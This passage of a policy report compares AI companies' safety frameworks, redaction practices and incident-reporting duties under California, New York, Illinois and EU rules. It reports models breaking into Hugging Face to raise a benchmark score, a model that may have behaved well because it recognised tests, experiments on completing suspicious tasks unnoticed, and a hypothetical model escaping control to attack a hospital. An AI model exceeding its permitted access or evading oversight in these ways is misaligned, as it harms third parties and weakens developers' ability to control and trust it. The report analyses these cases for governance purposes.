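The compliance framework, as Anthropic described it in December, covers all of these. Unusually, it deals with more kinds of danger than the voluntary framework, which was meant to go beyond the law. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes such weapons and some cyberattacks, so Anthropic can't drop these subjects from its compliance framework as it did from its voluntary one. This is some evidence that SB 53 keeps material public, at home and abroad, after a company no longer wants to publish it.

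There is no sign that Anthropic revised the compliance framework along with the policy. It had no need to, because version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* already left legal requirements that "exceed or differ from" the policy to separate documents. Anthropic's (2026) public log records each new version of the voluntary policy, down to minor clarifications, but it doesn't track the compliance framework. To find out whether Anthropic has changed its legally binding promises, a reader has to compare copies of the framework or look for the justification that SB 53 requires within 30 days of a material change.

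### Google's single framework

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The new version adds lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google doesn't mention SB 53 or the EU AI Act in the text, but a footnote with links to other companies' frameworks includes one to Anthropic's announcement about SB 53.

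OpenAI and Anthropic had both issued separate compliance documents by the time a GovAI researcher reviewed Google's update in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The researcher wrote that Google didn't appear to have done the same. The researcher also noticed that the framework now refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind", the company's AI laboratory, and that this was the first version to appear without a press release. Both changes would fit a document meant to serve a legal purpose, but Google hasn't explained either.

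European law has still influenced the wording. Google's framework now has a section on "risk acceptance determination", the Code's term for deciding whether a model's risks are low enough to go ahead. It also mentions "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" among its security measures. The same awkward phrase is a heading in both OpenAI's framework and the Code, and the two companies are unlikely to have come up with it independently.

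Google also covers manipulation, and goes somewhat further than OpenAI. It describes a level at which a model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Google calls this level exploratory and says the level may change substantially. It doesn't say how many people would have to change their minds or what counts as severe, but a critic could at least ask whether a particular model had reached the level. The list of changes in version 3.1 mentions a higher security standard for manipulation, so Google had already included the category in an earlier version.

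Google's framework includes European content without labeling it, so a Californian reader can't tell which commitments an authority could enforce, or whether Google regards the whole text as its framework under SB 53. In OpenAI's framework, she can see which promise applies to the EU and which to California.

### Why divide the documents by legal status

When Amazon rewrote its privacy policies in 2018, it gave Europeans and Americans different texts. For their frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic have instead put legally required promises in one document and voluntary ones in another, and readers everywhere can see both. Unlike a separate text for each country, this division can benefit the companies even when everyone reads both documents.

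The reason they give most openly is focus. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than expand to cover every legal obligation. OpenAI (2026) said in announcing its new framework that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document applied the relevant parts of it to specific regulatory duties.

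Definitions are a related problem. OpenAI points out that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. If a new training method produced a dangerous model with half the computing power that SB 53 specifies, the Act's definition of a frontier model wouldn't cover it, but a voluntary policy could. A company that used only the legal definitions might stop looking for dangers outside them, while one that used only its own might fail to cover something the law requires.

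Separate documents also make revision easier. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the compliance framework, and material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the Irish company. Researchers who want to change a test after learning something new would probably rather avoid that process. But Anthropic already publishes changes to its voluntary policy with reasons, so a legal duty to do so would have added less work than it might seem.

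Neither company mentions liability, but it may matter more than any of this, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise in its SB 53 framework. The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a company can benefit from dividing its documents. The dispute was about a rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that requires safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk.

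OpenAI's new framework has no such rule. It says only that OpenAI will use mitigations appropriate to a model's abilities and won't deploy a model while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. If OpenAI released a similar model now without those safeguards, a critic who relied on the new text would have to show that the remaining risk was unacceptable, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The critic could also argue that the Preparedness Framework still counts, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the older one for governance details. A court might accept that, but the case would be harder to make than it was in February.

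A developer that advertises a voluntary safeguard it doesn't use could still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements or face a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI. It would, however, avoid the penalty for not following its SB 53 framework.

### The risk of a legal minimum

One objection is that companies will include only what the law requires in the binding document. OpenAI says it designed its framework to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of various laws, and it presents the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that go further. In the binding document's section on outside experts, OpenAI begins by saying that it "may" seek their input. That wording may be enough for SB 53, but it does not give outside assessors a right to see a model or let readers judge whether OpenAI has consulted enough of them.

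The more demanding promises are therefore the easiest to withdraw. When Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, it changed a document that no regulator enforces. SB 53 would have allowed the same change in a compliance framework, as long as Anthropic published its reasons, so keeping the two documents separate didn't make the withdrawal possible. The separation may affect what happens between revisions, because a company that ignores a promise for three months risks a fine if the promise is in its SB 53 framework and criticism if it is in its voluntary policy.

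GovAI researchers had argued earlier that separate compliance documents were unnecessary, and in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* one of them tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single framework. A single framework makes it harder for a company to keep its serious commitments in a document without legal force, but it also gives the company a reason to write the entire text cautiously.

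Google's text partly justifies that worry. Google says it involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", but the researcher complains that it doesn't specify when it would do so or what they could see. The new governance section is one paragraph, in which Google says it has allocated responsibilities clearly but doesn't identify anyone who could block a release. Williams and Freund are more positive about Anthropic's voluntary policy, which provides for an officer to oversee compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether the company has followed its main procedures.

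Three companies are too few to show whether writing one document or two leads to firmer commitments. The companies also differed before either law took effect. Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind and made more detailed commitments than its competitors.

### How good the frameworks are

Two independent assessments give some idea of the frameworks' quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published by late 2025. They took 65 criteria from safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, their reasoning and any relevant quotations so that others could check their judgment.

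The scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap between such a company and the median was widest for governance, at 75 per cent against 20 per cent. No technical obstacle prevents a company from appointing a senior risk officer or involving its internal auditors, but the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

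All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would tolerate. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The legal definitions have since supplied part of what was missing. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage define how large a harm has to be before it counts, but not how probable it may be before OpenAI stops. Stelling and colleagues expect a proper tolerance to include both. A company could use the same definition whether it accepted a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-ten chance of 51 deaths.

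The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. It concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account. Its benchmark is demanding for such a young field, and the scores measure whether a document contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it. The study was done before SB 53 took effect and before OpenAI's compliance framework existed, so it provides a baseline. Scoring the 2026 documents on the same 65 criteria would show whether the laws had improved what companies write.

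The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. It gave the experts public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, then averaged their grades. Each expert decided how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't trace how a grade was reached the way they can with Stelling's scores. The panel also had a connection to the politics, since one member founded Encode, whose sister organisation sponsored SB 53.

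According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. That timing is consistent with the laws having prompted companies to add content, but doesn't prove it. The institute also found that the fuller texts have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause. The panel graded Anthropic's framework highest, with a B−, and no other company scored above OpenAI's C+.

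The table lists the panel's grades beside the names of the frameworks. The panel didn't assess Microsoft or Amazon. Most of the frameworks appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, the non-profit that first proposed such policies.

| Developer | Main framework before 2026 | Signed the Code's safety chapter | Panel's grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | B− |
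| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Yes | C+ |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | C |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | No | C− |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Yes | D |
| Mistral AI | No full published framework | Yes | F |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Not graded |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Yes | Not graded |

Whether a company signed the Code doesn't reliably predict what it publishes, because signatories send most of what they write only to the AI Office. Mistral signed but received an F, and the institute urged it to publish a full framework. Meta hadn't signed but did better than both Mistral and xAI.

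## Redaction: one published text, several levels of access

A company that has to publish a risk assessment can still redact parts of it, removing them from the published document while keeping them in the full version. Readers in Sacramento and Seoul then see the same redacted web page, while a regulator, an outside reviewer or some of the company's staff may have the full version.

### What the rules let a company remove

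When a developer publishes a document to comply with California's SB 53, it may remove only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. It must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a developer might write that it cut two paragraphs on how it detects intruders because they would help an intruder. It has to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for it allows, so it can say less if even that description would do harm.

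Two of these grounds are American. A developer in Paris couldn't remove a passage from its Californian framework just because French secrecy law required it. It would also have to show that the passage was, for example, a trade secret or a danger to public safety. An American developer under a federal secrecy order wouldn't need a second ground.

The EU Code lets signatories remove details from a public summary to protect safeguards or commercial secrets, and neither ground depends on the country. Measure 10.2's term, "sensitive commercial information", is looser than California's "trade secrets". Under the Code, signatories don't have to mark what they removed or explain why. Because the public document is a summary, readers can't tell whether a missing detail was dangerous, commercially sensitive or just too minor to include.

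The Code is stricter about what signatories can withhold from regulators. They may redact reports of serious incidents only as far as other EU law requires. A company may redact a Model Report to obey an American secrecy rule, but the Code makes no such exception for incident reports.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will have almost the same redaction rule as California. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White (2026) list the amended Act's grounds for redaction as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and compliance with state or federal law. Developers must justify their redactions and keep records of them.

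The bill New York's legislature first passed had a different list, which included the privacy of employees and customers. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, that bill also let the state's Attorney General and homeland security division see the unredacted text on request. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes other changes that brought the Act closer to SB 53, including the adoption of the same $500 million revenue threshold. California's redaction rule therefore seems to have spread de jure to at least one other American state, and a developer can probably publish the same redacted text in both.

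### An example with four paragraphs

Suppose a company writes a four-paragraph risk assessment. Paragraph 1 gives the results of tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons. Paragraph 2 explains how the company filtered dangerous material out of its training data, a method competitors would like to know. Paragraph 3 describes a trick that still gets past the safeguards, and paragraph 4 gives the reasons for releasing the model. Law A lets the company remove paragraphs 2 and 3. Law B, in another country, lets it remove only paragraph 3.

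If both laws require publication, the company has to publish paragraph 2 in country B. It could post a shorter version in country A, but people there could read the longer one and compare the two to see what the company had wanted to hide. Law A permits the company to remove paragraph 2 but doesn't require it to, so the company can comply with both laws by posting paragraphs 1, 2 and 4 everywhere.

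If law B requires only a confidential filing, the regulator in country B reads paragraph 2 and the public in both countries doesn't.

| What law B requires | Public in both countries can read | Regulator in country B can read |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Paragraphs 1, 2 and 4 | Paragraphs 1, 2 and 4 |
| Confidential filing | Paragraphs 1 and 4 | Paragraphs 1, 2 and 4 |

Redaction therefore means that a regulator can see more than the public, but members of the public seldom see different versions depending on where they live. When several laws require a company to publish the same document, the law that allows the least redaction determines what everyone can read. A country's strict limits on redaction reveal nothing to people abroad if it collects the documents in confidence.

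The result changes if law A forbids publication of paragraph 2, as an American export-control rule might. SB 53 wouldn't conflict with such a rule, because it allows redactions to comply with federal law. But if law B were a foreign statute without a similar exception, the company couldn't obey both laws. It would have to persuade one of the governments to exempt it or keep the model out of country B.

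California's law, SB 53, can serve as law B for a developer that has signed the EU Code. Suppose tests show that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons fail more often than a competitor's. The company might argue that this is sensitive commercial information under the Code, because publishing it could drive customers away. It would struggle to call the result a trade secret, which usually gives its owner an advantage because competitors don't know it. If the result belongs in the summary of risk assessments that SB 53 requires, Europeans can read it too.

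The Code is narrower on national security, which Measure 10.2 doesn't mention. This difference is unlikely to make much American material public, because the Code's public summaries are so general.

### What Anthropic removed from its risk reports

Anthropic has published several redacted risk reports, and outsiders have read and judged some of what it removed. It wrote these reports voluntarily, so they show how redaction works in practice but not how companies apply SB 53's rule.

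The first was a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It argued that the models posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as undermining safety research or hiding flaws in code. Anthropic (2025) said it removed some passages because they would have directly helped people misuse the models, and others because they would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public.

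The non-profit METR received Anthropic's sabotage risk report with and without the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions as relatively small. They covered technical details of Anthropic's data filtering and model training, the differences between model generations, and the progress of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was complete.

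METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified overall, but recommended that Anthropic summarise one hidden part of its argument that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model. In that part, Anthropic had estimated the increase in "effective compute", which measures computing power after allowing for better algorithms. In the final public version, Anthropic said it had shared such an estimate with METR but didn't give the figure.

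METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figure. But METR wrote that it relied on redacted information when it agreed that the risk was also low for Opus 4.1, so readers of the public report can't check that step.

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026 with five redacted passages. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR would have given operational security as a second reason for the public-safety redaction.

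METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. It agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. Its main doubts were about evidence that was already public. One was that the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests.

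Information that Anthropic had never put in the report seems to have affected METR's assessment more than the redacted passages did. METR privately asked more than two dozen questions and learned that Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward power-seeking, that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them, and that staff had checked those by hand. The answers led METR to downgrade a significant criticism to a minor one.

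Anthropic also told METR about flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published these facts. The public couldn't tell from the five marked gaps that these facts existed, because a redaction notice covers only text removed from the document.

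The reasons for redaction also changed slightly. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic said it had removed text that would "directly increase" the risk of misuse. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview two months later, Anthropic dropped the word "directly". Read literally, the new wording lets Anthropic remove text that would increase the risk only indirectly.

Some later redactions were much larger. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers several kinds of catastrophic risk, and its table of contents lists an entire appendix as redacted, including the appendix's title. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers only the part of that report about AI systems that automate research.

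Anthropic removed its whole account of one incident from the August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. Mythos 5 rated the incident among the most informative about alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. It concluded that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and argued that Anthropic could have published a version of the account without the sensitive details.

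Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but didn't restore the passage. A review by a company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent one, and the model's review included a conflict-of-interest statement for that reason. Still, readers could learn from it that the missing passage probably mattered, which they couldn't have learned from a redaction mark alone.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, shows how hard it is to judge a report with such a gap. He praised Anthropic for disclosing embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet, and was somewhat reassured, but only assuming it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". If the hidden incident was much worse than the published ones, he would draw the opposite conclusion.

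Documents that the law requires may still rely on these voluntary reports. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic refers readers to the August report for an explanation of its increased uncertainty, and links to a file whose name begins "Redacted Risk Report". SB 53's redaction rule covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act. It is unclear whether the rule also covers a voluntary report that such a document relies on.

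### Who sees the full version

Anthropic's voluntary policy sets several levels of access. In the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report and to try to give a short reason for each. The policy allows redactions on broader grounds than California does, including privacy and contracts with other companies, and Anthropic says the list of grounds isn't complete.

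| Reader | Version of the Risk Report |
|---|---|
| Public | Redacted |
| Staff with regular clearance | Minimal redactions |
| At least 200 employees | Complete |
| Outside reviewers, if there are any | Complete, except for redactions needed to obey the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights |

Until July, Anthropic promised in its policy to share the complete text with all staff who had regular clearance. It narrowed that access because some information that mattered to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It still expects the employees who see the complete text to object if the public version leaves out too much.

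That matters because Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The redactions meet that test if the officer in charge of the policy, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (trustees who help oversee the company) decides they do, and all four are part of Anthropic's own governance.

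According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review when these conditions aren't met. The Next Web reported that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report. So no outside reviewer had to decide whether Anthropic was right to remove the incident.

When Anthropic does commission a review, the reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They must keep details such as a model's size or cost confidential, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Different reviewers may read different sections, as long as at least one reads each part. A reviewer who read only the section on biological weapons might miss a contradiction with the section on security.

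### Security reasons and trade secrets

Removing the trick in paragraph 3 of the invented assessment protects the public as well as the company. Outside experts can often judge such a redaction without seeing the text. If a company says it removed instructions for getting past its safeguards, they know roughly what the text contained and why an attacker would want it.

The danger that justifies a redaction may also pass. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons hadn't run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. While the gap was open, disclosing it could have shown a terrorist that a contractor job offered a way around the filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published the account after closing the gap, partly to prompt other developers to look for similar problems. Neither SB 53 nor the Code sets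 a deadline for companies to restore text they removed for security reasons, so a company can leave a passage out long after it has fixed the flaw.

A trade-secret claim is harder to check. Whether a method for filtering data gives a company an advantage depends on what its competitors already do, which outsiders rarely know. The redacted paragraph might also show that the filter works badly, which would give the company a second reason to hide it, but the company would need to cite only the trade secret.

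The Opus 4.6 review is somewhat reassuring because METR read all five passages and found no sign that Anthropic was hiding bad news. But the review covers only one report, from a company that invited scrutiny, and one of the labels was still wrong. That mistake could matter more in a document published under SB 53, because the Act allows a developer to protect trade secrets but doesn't mention other commercially sensitive information. The developer might have had to publish the passage unless another ground applied.

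SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to explain redactions and keep the full text. If a developer writes that it removed "trade secrets about data filtering", critics can at least ask why readers don't need to know how well the filter works. California's Attorney General could demand the full text in an investigation and compare it with the explanation. If the explanation was materially misleading, the developer may also have broken the Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

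The redaction rule gives the public no way to challenge a removal, and a developer only has to keep the unredacted text for five years, even if people use the model for longer. If a developer released a model in January 2027 and withdrew it in January 2034, it could delete the hidden passages in January 2032, assuming the five years run from publication. Under New York's original bill, the developer would have had to keep them until January 2039, because the retention period was as long as the model was in use plus five years.

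A company can also avoid the redaction rule by never writing the sensitive paragraph. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can describe its data filter in one vague sentence and have no redaction to explain.

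## Filings, audits and annexes owed to one jurisdiction

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get a higher score on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill that OpenAI was testing them on. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that OpenAI admitted its part in a blog post the week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Both announcements were public, but an incident report required by law goes to a government agency, which generally doesn't have to show it to the public.

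### Whether the attack was reportable

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. But in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that the Act didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that its author, state senator Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake.

Most of the Act's definition depends on serious harm. Those parts cover harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury. The attack isn't known to have hurt anyone or caused the $1 billion in damage that would make it a catastrophe.

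The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But somebody would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and didn't merely find a way out. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected even to the phrase "loss of human control", because the models were working on a task that OpenAI had given them.

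The same four categories appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. California's definition, including its gap, has therefore spread through legislation.

The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers the attack more clearly. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, so its first report was due by 26 July at the latest. It is unclear whether OpenAI's early warning to European officials was the report the Code requires.

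### Four reports on one incident

A more harmful attack would trigger reports in all four jurisdictions. Suppose a developer sells a model throughout the United States and Europe. At 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, it discovers that the model has escaped its control and attacked a hospital's computers in Lyon, injuring a patient. The developer owes reports to three states as well as the EU, because none of the American definitions specifies where the injury must happen.

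| Recipient | Time allowed | Latest date | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 4 March | Anonymised totals in yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois: the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | 4 March | Anonymised totals in yearly reports, the first due by 2029 |
| EU: the AI Office | 5 days for a serious cyberattack | 6 March | Nothing, unless the AI Office or the company publishes it |
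| California: the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 16 March | Anonymised totals in yearly reports from 2027 |

If patients are still in imminent danger, all three states also require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. If the attack had permanently disabled the hospital's systems, the company would have had to report by 3 March.

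The time limits also start at different points. California's limit for incident reports, in the text published by Counsel Stack, runs from the discovery of the incident. In New York and Illinois, it runs from when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. A company that suspects an incident but hasn't finished investigating may still have time to report in California after New York's deadline has passed.

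The American reports can be very short. They must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. On the California and New York forms, the company must also state whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Code requires much more, including the chain of events, the victims and the company's response. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days after that, it must submit a final report that explains the root cause and describes the model outputs that led to the harm.

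The company could send one full account to all four governments, but it has less reason to do this than to publish a single framework. The governments are unlikely to compare the reports in public, and the company may not want to give the states information they didn't ask for. A confidential report is therefore much easier to tailor to each jurisdiction than a web page.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The yearly totals will omit trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, but companies may not stay anonymous for long, because so few developers train models of this size. California may pass reports to its legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which aren't limited to American ones, so a regulator in Seoul might receive a report that the public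 there can't see.

### Filings that don't depend on an incident

California also collects information about unreleased models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that every three months, developers must send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The California Legislature requires only a summary of each assessment and exempts these summaries from public-records requests. A company may use a model to write code or run experiments for months before the public knows it exists, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

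New York and Illinois require the same summaries on the same schedule, although a company can arrange a different schedule. The risks of using a model inside the company don't depend on which state requires the summary, so the company can probably send the same text to all three states, though doing so doesn't make the text public.

From 1 January 2027, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the cost of administering the Act. The statement lists the names under which the company does business, its offices in the state, three contacts, and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least five per cent. The developer must renew the statement every two years. Illinois introduces a similar statement on the same date but requires yearly renewal. Both states can fine a company $1,000 for each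 day it fails to file.

Both states must publish a list of the large developers that have filed these statements, so a researcher in Seoul will be able to see which companies accept that the law covers them. California's SB 53 doesn't give outsiders this information, so they often have to guess. The lists won't show whether a missing company is exempt or has failed to file.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes a comparable duty. Article 32 requires companies whose AI systems exceed a threshold of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to submit the results to the science minister, but not to publish them. The official in Seoul may therefore receive a Korean filing about a model while officials in neighbouring countries have to rely on the framework published for California.

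### Illinois's published audits

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California's legislators dropped a similar proposal, and New York has no such requirement. The law firm Cooley (2026) says audits move regulation from disclosure towards verification.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, including the rule that the company must follow its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to the unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act, although the company can require that they be read on its premises without taking notes.

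Her report must describe any material departures from the rules, with the company's explanation and her recommendations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real responsibility for compliance. Many of the frameworks that researchers scored in 2025 were weak on these governance matters.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, where people in any country can read them. It sends the same redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Unlike the AI Office with a Model Report, these authorities initially see no more of the audit than the public does. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, which suggests legislators expected the authorities to obtain some.

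People outside Illinois could learn from the audit whether a company follows its framework, as well as what the framework says. If the company has one framework for all three states, the Illinois auditor will be checking promises the company also made to Californians. She might find, for example, that it skipped a safety test it had promised to run on every new model. California's Attorney General could use that finding, and foreign journalists could report it.

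Cooley warns that an audit report may become a "roadmap" for regulators by showing where a company's practice differs from its policy, and that it may serve as evidence in lawsuits. The firm advises developers to consider how legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers, applies to the audit. A cautious company may also redact heavily or make its framework vaguer before the first audit. The Act's redaction rule is almost the same as California's.

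A company with a weak framework can also pass a compliance audit. If the company promises in its framework to consult outside experts where appropriate, the auditor can check whether it did, but the Act doesn't require her to judge whether it should have promised more.

### When a company would write an annex

The three states' laws are similar enough that a company can usually comply with all of them in one document. Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require as identical. Both states cover the same ten subjects, but California requires a developer to say how it "approaches" each one, while New York's amended Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

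If New York enforces that difference, a company could add the detail to its common framework or put it in a New York annex. Anyone could read it online either way, but the choice would affect which authorities can penalise the company for breaking the additional promises.

California, New York and Illinois can each penalise a developer for not following its framework. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can impose $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that breaks a promise in its common framework could therefore owe up to $3 million the first time and $7 million the next, assuming that all three states sue and each counts one violation. If the promise is only in a New York annex, the maximums are $1 million and $3 million, although California or Illinois could still argue that the annex is part of the company's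 framework, or sue over a misleading statement.

Siegmann and Anderljung compare offering one version with offering several. This liability is part of their *V*, the cost of extending compliance to other markets, which is otherwise almost zero for a document. The fines are small for the largest developers, so liability alone may not justify an annex for one jurisdiction. It could matter more for a promise the company expects to struggle to keep.

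When jurisdictions define a term differently, a company can usually adopt the wider definition in a single text, as OpenAI did with manipulation. It needs an annex only if it wants to limit the wider promise to the jurisdiction that requires it, as OpenAI did with some clauses that apply only in the EU. Among safety frameworks, those clauses are the closest equivalent to the state-specific sections in privacy policies.

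Companies have a stronger reason to write a separate document when a jurisdiction prescribes its form. A safety framework would not normally list a company's New York offices or its five per cent shareholders. But Illinois also requires large developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. Developers would have little reason to keep a version without that format for everyone else, so this requirement will probably spread to the common document.

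Local deadlines usually lead to separate filings, because a company can describe its incident procedure in one framework and still report to each agency on a different day. New York could later require more local documents. For example, its office may consider requiring companies to publish information after an incident. A company could then publish that information for every incident or only for those that New York's law covers.

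### Similar laws in several places

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026: six state bills, the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter, the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a model law proposed by Anthropic. It found that under all nine, developers should adopt a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted or summarised form, assess their models' risks, and take steps to reduce those risks.

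The rules differ more in which models and harms they cover. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, listed only three models above the American threshold and about 15 between the two. CSIS concludes that in practice California's law, SB 53, would cover only OpenAI and xAI. That list is probably too short, since outsiders can only estimate the computing power used to train most models, and Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53.

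CSIS doubts that the EU exported its model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced the 10²⁶ threshold before the EU had finished its Act, and many of the same companies, academics and campaigners then worked on several sets of rules at once, which CSIS calls coevolution. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, and then led one of the groups that drafted the EU Code.

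The evidence of copying is stronger among American states. New York replaced its original RAISE Act with a text that matches long passages of California's SB 53. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" once Newsom signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same core template. However, CSIS misstates the usual deadline for incident reports in Illinois as 15 days, when the Act allows 72 hours.

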